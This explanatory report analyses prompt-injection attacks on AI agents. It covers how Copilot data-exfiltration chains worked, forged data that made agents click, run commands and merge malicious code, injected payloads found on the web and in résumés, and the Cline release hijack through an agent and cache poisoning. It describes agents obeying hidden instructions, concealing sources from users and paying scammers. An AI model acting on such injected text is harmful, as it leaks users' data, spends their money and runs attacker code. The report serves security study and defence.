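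The third link, a tool that can do harm, was less obvious. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic study of the case, points out that Copilot could not send emails on its own. But it could put links and images in its answers. To display an image, a browser requests it from the address in the answer, and that address can carry stolen data.

The researchers spent most of their effort getting past the checks. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from its answers but missed some less common ways of writing a link, which gave the researchers an attack that worked if the victim clicked. To avoid needing a click, they had Copilot produce an image, which a browser loads automatically. But the browser blocked the image because Microsoft's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material.

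So the researchers searched the approved sites for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A feature of SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service did it without an invitation. The victim's browser requested the image from Microsoft, and Microsoft's server forwarded the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

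The last safeguard was that the victim might notice the attack. Copilot can cite the documents it used for an answer, but the email also got Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral say that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

The researchers did not test what an attacker would gain. Their server received the data, but the data came from their own demonstration, so they did not have to find a secret worth selling.

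Ravia calls the attack "zero-click". The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral state this in their threat model, where they assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally for normal work and that the company's spam filter delivers the email. Both are modest assumptions for an office where people use Copilot every day, though the attacker couldn't have known when the theft would happen or which documents Copilot would have in its context.

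Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, though he doesn't say how Microsoft checked. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle. It targeted a real product, but they report no exploitation by criminals.

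### SearchLeak: theft by link

A year later, the data-security company Varonis stole data from the same assistant in a different way. A link to Copilot's search page can contain the text of a search. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated this text as a prompt and acted on it as soon as the page opened, so a single click on the link was enough to deliver the attacker's instructions and make Copilot follow them.

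SearchLeak counts as a direct injection because the text came through the user's own channel, even though the user was the victim. A company that worries only about what its assistant reads in emails and web pages would have overlooked this route.

The potentially harmful tool was Copilot's search, which covered everything the victim had permission to see, including mail, calendar entries and shared files. The payload was an instruction for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

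Two checks should have stopped the image from loading. The first converted such images to plain text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. The second check, the content security policy, blocked the attacker's site but allowed Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it sent the stolen text to the attacker's server.

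Filters that look for suspicious links were unlikely to help because, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out, the link led to a genuine Microsoft site.

Varonis lists salaries and acquisition plans among the information an attacker could have taken. That list describes what Copilot could reach. In the published example, the attack takes only the subject line of a single email. Even a subject line can be valuable, since many contain a login code. The Next Web notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes, so a thief would have had to use one quickly.

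Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, describes the flaw as fully mitigated and requiring no action from customers. It gives the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier for a reported vulnerability, and lists it as not exploited. Varonis published the details 11 days after the advisory.

A staged attack can still be recorded as a real one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that uses AI-generated text. Its entry on SearchLeak, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), describes the theft as "directly causing harm", although no victim is known.

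### Old web faults and a new way to reach them

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used prompt injection to put data into an image's address, then relied on ordinary web faults to send it outside the company. The fault in Teams and Bing is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. Security teams have known about such faults for more than a decade. Varonis argues that SearchLeak could succeed only with the injection, the race condition and the forgery together.

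Microsoft could break either attack chain by fixing a conventional flaw, without solving the much harder problem of a model that follows instructions from untrusted sources. But blocking one route for stolen data leaves others open, and researchers found a route through Bing a year after they had found one through Teams.

Willison's post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes the attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Ana's assistant has all three whenever it reads a stranger's email while it can search her mailbox and send mail.

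Varonis also found two variants in the consumer version of Copilot. In *Reprompt* (2026), one click on a link again started the attack. A safeguard against leaks covered only the first in a series of web requests, and the attacker's server could send new instructions after each reply, even after the victim closed the page. The attack did not require the victim to have connected any other apps. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. The flaw did not affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

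The attack in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) read data from accounts the user had connected to Copilot, such as Gmail and Google Drive, and sent it out through Copilot's own tool for fetching web pages. A separate flaw let a web page change Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary of that page. Varonis says that the planted memory persists "forever", but that users can delete it in their settings. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence of exploitation. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft applied the fix on its servers, so users had nothing to install.

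### Agent data injection

All the Copilot attacks give the model an order. In the attacks described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, which a team from Seoul National University and elsewhere posted in July 2026, the attacker instead forges a fact that the agent trusts. The agent then carries on with the user's task using this false information.

An email, for example, contains facts filled in by the mail service, such as the sender's address, and text the sender can write freely. The agent's software passes both to the model as one text, with punctuation marking where each part begins and ends. The model infers what that punctuation probably means, whereas an ordinary program would follow strict rules. If the body of an email contains text that looks like the start of another, the model may treat the message as two emails, the second apparently from a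 colleague.

The paper uses symbols to distinguish a data injection from an ordinary instruction injection. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which is inside *U* in both cases. In an instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if it had received (*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*), and in a data injection, almost as if it had received (*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*). A defence that stops the model from treating the attacker's text as instructions therefore doesn't necessarily stop it from treating that text as trusted data.

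Besides a place to plant the text, the attacker needs to know roughly how the agent arranges its data. If the software runs on a personal computer, the attacker can install a copy and examine it. Some formats exist only on the vendor's servers, and the researchers had to jailbreak the model to get those. Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini, with varying effort.

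#### A forged button

A web agent's software turns each page into a text summary that numbers every button, and the model clicks a button by giving its number. On a test shopping site, researchers posted a product review containing text that looked like the summary's entry for a "Read More" button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

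The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random labels instead of consecutive numbers, so the attacker couldn't predict which label to copy. Reports of staged attacks seldom mention products that resisted, but this result is useful because it suggests a simple defence.

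#### A forged author

Programmers use the website GitHub to store code and discuss faults in it. Anybody can comment on a public project, so a careful programmer might tell a coding agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer recommended. The researchers posted a comment that included text made to look like a second comment, apparently from a maintainer, recommending a command. The agent mistook this text for a real maintainer's comment and, after the programmer approved, ran the command on the programmer's machine. In the demonstration on Anthropic's Claude Code, the command installed a software package that the attacker had chosen.

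The attack also worked on OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers forged senders in email and the chat service Slack too. ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender of an email, and Claude Code attributed a Slack message to the channel's administrator. If Ana told her assistant to act only on messages from landlords she knows, a similar forgery might get around her rule.

#### A forged record of a check

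The researchers asked the same three coding agents to review a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code, and to merge it into the project if it looked good. The pull request's description contained text that imitated the agent's own record of fetching the code but showed a harmless change. The agent treated the code as already fetched, reviewed the harmless change and, with the user's approval, merged the real, malicious one.

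### What the measured rates cover

The paper's success rates come from simulated tests, not from the product demonstrations, so they aren't rates for Claude Code or Codex.

One test gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a tool result containing forged data and asked simple questions, such as who had written the first comment. With records in JSON, a common structured format, the models gave the attacker's answer between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time. With web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. A wrong answer counted as a successful attack, so these rates measure only how often the models misread the data, not whether the later steps of an attack would work. Even when the forged JSON had the wrong punctuation, GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer between 35.8% and 43.3% of the time.

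Another test ran a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo's simulated applications. When the agent had no protection beyond the model's own training, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 instruction injections.

This contrast shows that protection against hidden instructions doesn't carry over to forged data. A filter called Llama Prompt Guard 2, for instance, detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. The contrast doesn't support The Hacker News's broader conclusion that defences now work well against hidden instructions, because AgentDojo's instruction payloads are fixed and well known, while the data injections were new. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat defences that had looked almost perfect against fixed payloads like AgentDojo's.

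Other defences did better. Progent's rules on tool calls reduced the success rate to 22.2%. Adding random tags to the names of data fields, the same idea that protected Atlas, reduced it to 28.7% and barely affected the agent's ordinary work. The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a list it was adding up. Only the strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

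### Why approval prompts did not inform the user

Claude in Chrome asked for permission before it clicked, and all three coding agents ask by default before they run a command. These prompts should have stopped the attacks. They failed because they gave the user either too little information or information that came from the deceived model.

The permission prompt in Claude in Chrome showed that Claude was trying to click on the site, but not which button or why. A user who had just asked for a summary of several reviews had no reason to refuse. In the attack with the forged comment, Claude Code's prompt showed the command and a description saying that the maintainer had suggested the package. The model had treated the comment as genuine, so it repeated the false claim to the user. For the merge, the prompt showed the command and the proposal's number, but nothing about the code.

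A developer could have found the malicious code by opening the proposal on GitHub, but according to the paper, having to do so defeats the purpose of using an agent for the review. The paper's claim that users would probably approve is a judgement based on what the prompts showed, not on a measurement of how ordinary users behave.

LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck, an automated reviewer, had similar trouble. It uses a model to judge whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14. For the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which would have misdirected the human's review.

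A better prompt would take its facts from the software instead of the model. The software in a web agent has to match a number to a real button before it can click it, so it could show the user that the agent is about to press "Buy Now", however the model describes the button. The approval gate that Shayoni and colleagues tested works on a similar principle.

Even a good approval prompt protects only users who leave it on. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a mode in Anthropic's Chrome assistant called "Act without asking". If a user has chosen this mode, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can make it read the user's mail silently.

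### The cases compared

| Attack | Entry point | What the user does | Permissions the agent needs | Harm shown | Fixed? | Evidence of criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from an outsider | Uses Copilot as usual | Read mail and files | Private data sent out | Yes, May 2025 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Clicks once | Search mail, calendar and files | Email title sent out | Yes, by June 2026 | None reported |
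| Reprompt | Link to a Microsoft site | Clicks once | Use the victim's open Copilot session | Personal details sent out | Yes, January 2026 | None reported |
| CoSnitch | Link, or a web page for the memory flaw | Clicks once, or asks for a summary | Read connected accounts, or write to memory | Mailbox data sent out, memory changed | Yes, August 2026 | None reported |
| Forged button | Product review | Asks for a summary and, in Claude in Chrome, approves a click | Click on web pages | "Buy Now" clicked | No fix known in July 2026 | None reported |
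| Forged author | GitHub comment | Asks for the maintainer's fix and approves a command | Run commands | Attacker's command run | No fix known in July 2026 | None reported |
| Forged check | Pull request | Asks for a review and approves a merge | Merge code | Malicious code merged | No fix known in July 2026 | None reported |

The number of clicks an attack needs is a poor guide to how hard it would be in practice. EchoLeak needed none, but the attacker had to wait for the user to ask a suitable question. SearchLeak needed a click, but criminals persuade people to click every day, and the attacker could then choose what to search for. The two GitHub attacks needed a particular request and an approval from the user, but programmers who use agents for such work make those requests routinely.

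No entry in the last column rules out an unnoticed theft. But in the Copilot cases, published instructions were little help to criminals, because Microsoft runs the service itself and had fixed each flaw by the time Aim or Varonis explained it.

Agent data injection became public under less favourable conditions, as Choi told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any fix, shipped or planned. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed to the researchers that the attack is valid, while Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. The researchers are also releasing their benchmark and attack code so that vendors can test against it, which makes it available to attackers as well. In July 2026 The Hacker News knew of no public report of criminal use, but the paper was at most weeks old, so the lack of reports meant little.

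## Injected instructions found on the live web

Researchers can learn whether criminals are trying to steal through AI agents by searching public web pages for hidden instructions. This is quicker than waiting for victims to come forward, because a theft through an agent may leave no trace. Google, a team of academic researchers and several security companies published such searches in 2026. They found thousands of hidden instructions, but few had anything to do with theft. Most came from site owners who dislike bots, and others came from job applicants and, in one case, a large cloud company.

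### Searching a copy of the web

Common Crawl is a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. In April 2026, Google described a search of several snapshots. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini, Google's language model, then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fit the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

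The later stages are necessary because most text that looks like an injection comes from people writing about injections. Google's early attempts mainly turned up research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. One such article is *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A keyword search would flag it several times because it reproduces payloads from a dozen cases and opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow them.

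*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Soheil Khodayari and colleagues, measures how common injected instructions are on the web. The team searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They reviewed the 27,860 matches and kept 12,075, rejecting the other 57% as false positives.

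Some of the 12,075 confirmed payloads are probably errors. The reviewers labelled many matches in groups, and they accepted every match in an HTTP header without examining it further. A header is technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and a browser doesn't display. Accepting these matches was reasonable because a header wouldn't normally contain an order to an AI, but at least 5,408 of the confirmed payloads were accepted this way.

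The confirmed payloads were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, and on only 285 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 payloads through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. These extra payloads help show what people write, but not how common it is, because the team searched the two services only for pages that contained the phrases.

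### What the payloads are for

The table gives the main purposes Khodayari and colleagues assigned to the 15,387 payloads. Some payloads have more than one purpose, so the counts overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Payloads | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the AI's output with nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
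| Replace the AI's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a website or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Make the AI run a damaging command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common template, used in 3,504 payloads, tells the agent to return random numbers. Others ask for a story about a tiger or a unicorn. Khodayari and colleagues class these nonsense payloads as offensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil the data collected by scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) might well call them self-defence. The line between attack and defence is therefore somewhat arbitrary for this category, which is the largest. The line is much clearer for theft, which only 13 payloads attempt. Nine of them ask for the agent's system prompt and four for other secrets.

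Google gives no counts but describes a similar mixture. Its team found pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, and notes from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include extra context. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few payloads were meant to steal data or delete files. Google's example of attempted theft is a website author's experiment, and its team thought the file-deleting command it shows was unlikely to work. The team saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

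In the Common Crawl data, the site's operator had planted 80.6% of the payloads. Another 17.6% were in material that somebody had placed on another company's platform, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% (220 payloads) were in comments and similar posts by users. The attacks on Claude in Chrome and Claude Code are of this last kind, in which a stranger writes a review or comment on a site the user trusts. Such payloads are evidently uncommon, at least on the pages Common Crawl can reach. But the team searched for phrases worded as instructions, and a forged button or a forged maintainer's comment contains no such phrases, so the search would have missed most attacks of that type.

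### A 32% rise from an unknown base

Google repeated its search on later snapshots and found 32% more detections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers.

Google doesn't say how many detections there were. A rise from 25 to 33 is 32%, and so is a rise from 25,000 to 33,000, but chance could easily produce the smaller one. The size of the snapshots also varies, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. If the February snapshot was larger, it would probably contain more malicious pages even if the web hadn't changed.

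Copying makes page counts even less reliable. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of all payloads, and one of those templates appeared on 540 pages of a single host. One person can therefore add hundreds of detections by editing the layout of one large site. The number of hosts would better measure how many people are taking part.

The same team checked older copies of their pages in the Internet Archive. Where an older copy existed, 93% of the pages already had a payload three months earlier, and 66% had one a year earlier. These figures make payloads look longer-lived than they are, because the check could only include pages that still had a payload in October 2025. When the team opened pages in January 2026, about a third of the payloads they had found in ordinary page elements were gone.

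Google's forecast that attacks will grow has a better argument behind it than the 32% figure. Agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to cut the cost of an attack. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it doesn't measure attacks. AI News (2026) covered the post under the claim that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", which is unsupported because Google found injected text on pages but no hijacked agents.

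### Whether models obey what they read

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to real payloads. They asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 different payloads, each left on the page where it was found. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in total, and people checked every answer.

The plain-text format removes HTML, the code that structures a web page. The HTML format keeps that code, and the raw response also includes the headers. The snapshot is a structured outline of the page as a browser renders it, similar to the summaries that web agents use.

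| Page format | Model obeyed the payload | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Altogether, the models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models given plain text followed them most often, in 8.0% of runs. Closed commercial models such as GPT followed them in five of 800 runs.

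The team attributes the difference between formats to clues in the code. A model that reads the HTML can tell that a sentence was in a comment or an invisible element. Once software strips out the code, the hidden sentence looks like any other. Developers who convert pages to plain text to shorten them therefore also remove the evidence that a sentence was hidden.

Failed runs may explain part of the gap between HTML and plain text. HTML and raw responses are long, and many exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. A model that produces no summary hasn't resisted the injected instructions. But even with failed runs excluded, models followed the instructions about 1.4% of the time with HTML, compared with 3.9% with plain text, so failures can't explain the whole gap. The real gap may still be narrower, because the small models had the most trouble with long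 inputs and also followed injected instructions most often.

The rate with snapshots may also be low because software that builds an outline from the visible page leaves out hidden text, so the model never received the payload. Similarly, a payload in a header can't appear in the plain text of a page. The rates for the four formats therefore depend on both whether the payload reaches the model and whether the model obeys it.

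The closed models pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates apply to the payloads people actually plant, which are mostly crude and never change. Skilled attackers in the Gray Swan competition did better against some models, even though they also had to hide what they had done. The models tested on the planted payloads only wrote summaries, so one that followed an injected instruction could give a strange answer but couldn't send an email or spend money.

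### Fraudulent pages

Two reports by security companies describe pages that look much more criminal. Both companies sell protection against such pages, and Palo Alto Networks lists four of its products in its report's opening summary. However, both reports name the sites.

Unit 42 searched data collected by its company's systems and listed 22 techniques for hiding or wording a payload. Its main case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contains 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The scammer used white text on a white background, zero-size text, several languages, and code that assembles the payload only after the page has loaded. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of a malicious injection aimed at an AI ad reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed one.

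The article's broader statistics are harder to use. It attributes 14.2% of detections to data destruction and 28.6% to irrelevant output, without saying how many detections there were. It also rates severity by the payload author's apparent intent, because Unit 42 has little information on which attacks succeed. One website with a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", whether or not any agent with database access has ever visited it.

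In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a web page that poses as documentation for Python software and tries to take money from agents. Hidden text tells the agent that it can fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and gives a link for paying by card. The page also gives instructions for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammer's wallet. The scammer repeated the offer in the page's structured data, which is meant for search engines and which some agents may trust more than the rest of the page. Human visitors can see the payment options too, so the page can also cheat programmers who don't use an agent.

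This scammer also tried to bring visitors to the page, which is the first step in the attack. The page is full of keywords that raise its ranking in searches for the fake software's name, and ten GitHub repositories link to similar sites. An agent looking for help with a coding problem could plausibly end up on one of them.

Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which had a web browser and a payment tool, using 26 different models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page was real, but the test was a simulation with no real money, and Zscaler had given the agent no spending limit in order to measure the worst case. Zscaler's claim of "measurable real-world impact" is therefore too strong. A product that requires its owner's approval before paying might well have stopped all four payments.

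The scammer's wallet had received payments, but according to SC Media none of them matched the sum on the page, and Zscaler suspects that the owner had used the wallet in earlier schemes. So there is no sign that an agent paid in cryptocurrency. Card payments wouldn't show up in the wallet, so people may still have lost money that way. A Zscaler research director speculated to SC Media that the scammer chose small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits of typical agents.

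The OECD's incident monitor overstated this case, as it had with SearchLeak. Its *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes "financial losses" to the pages Zscaler found, but Zscaler documented none.

Zscaler's other case was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to rank the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when they also had the genuine site to compare. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Giving models the genuine site to compare therefore seems to be an effective defence against this trick.

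The two companies' cases overlap. Both list the same website, a supposed running blog that tells agents to buy a pair of shoes, and Zscaler links it to the GitHub account behind the fake documentation. Treating the reports as independent would count at least one scammer twice.

### Job applicants

The best data on what share of documents contain injected instructions comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used two detectors to examine 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The first flags text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as the background, then has a language model judge whether somebody hid it on purpose. The second gives a model an image of the page and the text that software extracts from it, and asks the model to identify anything a human reader couldn't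 see.

About 1% of the résumés contained a hidden injection, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages in Common Crawl. A higher rate isn't surprising, because applicants have something definite to gain and good reason to think a machine will read the document. But the study also uses a broader definition of injection. More than 90% of these injections contain no instructions, only hidden lists of skills or invented experience. If only instructions count, the rate drops below one résumé in a thousand. Hidden keywords can also work on simple keyword-matching software that doesn't use a language model, so many of these applicants may not have been thinking of AI.

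The study also shows why a count of injections should be compared with the total number of résumés. The share of résumés with hidden injections rose sharply in 2024 and then fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number with injections kept growing because hireEZ received more résumés. That number alone would make it look as if applicants were still becoming more likely to cheat.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common hidden text is, but did not measure whether it got anyone an interview. One of the researchers works at hireEZ, which has built both detectors into its systems.

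False facts in a résumé can work better than instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026) explains that many screening systems copy a résumé into fixed fields, such as skills and employers, before scoring it. A false skill fits into one of these fields, much as in agent data injection, but an instruction to approve the candidate doesn't. If the model reads the whole résumé, instructions can work better. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with equally qualified candidates, instructions succeeded 59.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 7.4% for descriptive text, though DeepSeek-V3.2 was about equally vulnerable to both.

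Any advantage also depends on how many other applicants do the same. *ResumeShield* cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when few people used it, but not when many did.

Employers use the same technique. Khodayari and colleagues found payloads in application forms, meant to expose applicants who had an AI agent fill in the form.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

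In December 2026, a developer found a payload in responses he received through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, where no search of web pages would have found it. He had been using the tool to manage his account with the Chinese cloud computing company for about an hour when some of his requests began to fail. They returned a long block of English text addressed to an AI agent instead of the usual response.

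The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the injected text, all of it unrelated to what the developer had asked for. The items were the computer's login name, the user's email address in the programming tool Git, the public internet address and the location of the project's code, along with the agent's name and model, its task, its operating instructions and the tools it was allowed to use.

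The developer checked whether somebody had tampered with his connection and found that the server had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a Chinese news report, he got the same text from a different program, but only if it sent the official tool's exact name and version. When he changed a detail, he got ordinary errors. These checks come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but the company soon confirmed the main point.

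Alibaba Cloud said that frequent requests from an AI agent had triggered a security measure, and that it wanted the information to tell suspicious automated traffic from normal use. It promised to take such measures only with conclusive evidence of abuse, and to stop sending them as prompts. The Hacker News points out that this explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text in response to a single request.

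The case is unusual because the company admitted sending the payload and the payload arrived through a tool that customers had good reason to trust. A rule that agents should only obey text from known companies would not have helped. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent handed over the information, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any.

### Where the searches can't see

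Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawlers, so it contains hardly anything from Facebook, LinkedIn or X. Google says people have seen injections on social media, but it is leaving those for a separate study. None of these searches covered email, which is how EchoLeak got in and is the obvious way to attack Ana's assistant. We therefore can't use the web page counts to estimate, even roughly, how many payloads are in people's inboxes.

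The searches miss some payloads on public pages too. Khodayari and colleagues looked for known phrases in text, so they would have missed payloads in images, most payloads in other languages and many of the encoded ones that Unit 42 describes. A site can also show its payload only to visitors that look like AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page. The researchers therefore call their results a lower bound.

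For the first link, the searches show that payloads are on pages an agent could read, but not that any agent read them. An agent that opened pages at random would meet one of the known payloads about once in 124,000 pages, and probably less often if it kept to popular sites, since the 10,000 most visited domains had lower rates. But agents don't choose pages at random. The scammer with the fake Python software needed only to rank highly for one obscure search, and the average across the web doesn't indicate the risk to an agent making that search.

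For the second link, there are only the simulated tests by Khodayari and colleagues and by Zscaler.

Site owners probably have better evidence of how often real agents follow injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 payloads, on 18 hosts, that work as traps by telling a visiting agent to contact a particular address or otherwise reveal itself. The owner could then find agents that obeyed in the server's logs. Another 2,499 payloads test the visitor, for example by telling it to include a certain word in a reply or a form. The owners could count how often agents obey, but none of these studies includes such a count.

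## Confirmed exploitation of agents by prompt injection

Two cases from 2026 offer good evidence that outsiders used prompt injection on deployed agents, with real consequences. In February, somebody published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, very probably after using prompt injection to steer an agent that sorted the project's bug reports. In May, somebody took three billion crypto tokens from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both attacks happened largely in public, so others could check much of what happened in each, though some steps are still inferred.

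### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that its makers say has about 5 million installs. They develop it on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On 21 December 2025, they set up an agent to respond to new issues. Each new issue started a run of Anthropic's Claude Code on a temporary server, and the software pasted the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions.

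According to *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, the agent could read, write and edit files, search the web, fetch pages and run any command. Its access to GitHub was narrower. It could read the project's code and write to issues but not change the code, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident. The only secret directly within the agent's reach was the key Cline used to pay for Claude.

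#### The route through the cache

The agent had no credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache with a nightly job that did. GitHub keeps this store of files so that a project's automated jobs don't have to download the same software libraries every time. Any job on the project's main branch can read and write the cache. The nightly job, which published a test version of Cline, loaded its libraries from the cache. Willison (2026) points out that both jobs used the same name for the stored files.

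A job can't overwrite a file in the cache. But since 20 November 2025, GitHub has deleted the least recently used files as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 GB; before that, it did so only every 24 hours. In a technique called cache poisoning, an attacker who can run commands in one job can therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine files, then save tampered ones under the same name. The nightly job loads and runs the tampered files, which gives the attacker the publishing credentials. These credentials also worked for ordinary releases, because the online stores don't issue separate ones for test versions. Khan had already released a tool that automates the cache poisoning.

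Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the project, using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. His issue title claimed that the agent had to install a helper package before it could use GitHub's command-line tool. The model installed the package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The package ran a script of his as soon as the installation began, so the model could not inspect it first.

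#### From the first report to the release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Meanwhile, his test copy was public, so anyone could read the issue titles he had tried.

Someone apparently used Khan's trick against the real Cline project. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account called glthub-actions, with a lower-case L in place of the first i, had opened the issue on the project on 27 January, US Eastern time. Its title was worded almost the same as Khan's. About five minutes later the attacker closed the issue and renamed it "user error".

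Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue appeared, but the theft must have happened later if the attacker went through the cache. The nightly job had run at about 2 a.m. UTC, nearly two hours before the issue was opened, and would not run again for most of a day. Several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February then failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of his own tool.

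Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan they had working credentials for two of the stores. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. But Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the store for JavaScript packages, and npm's management page had not listed the exposed token.

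On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about eight hours, until Cline marked the version as withdrawn.

#### What is documented and what is inferred

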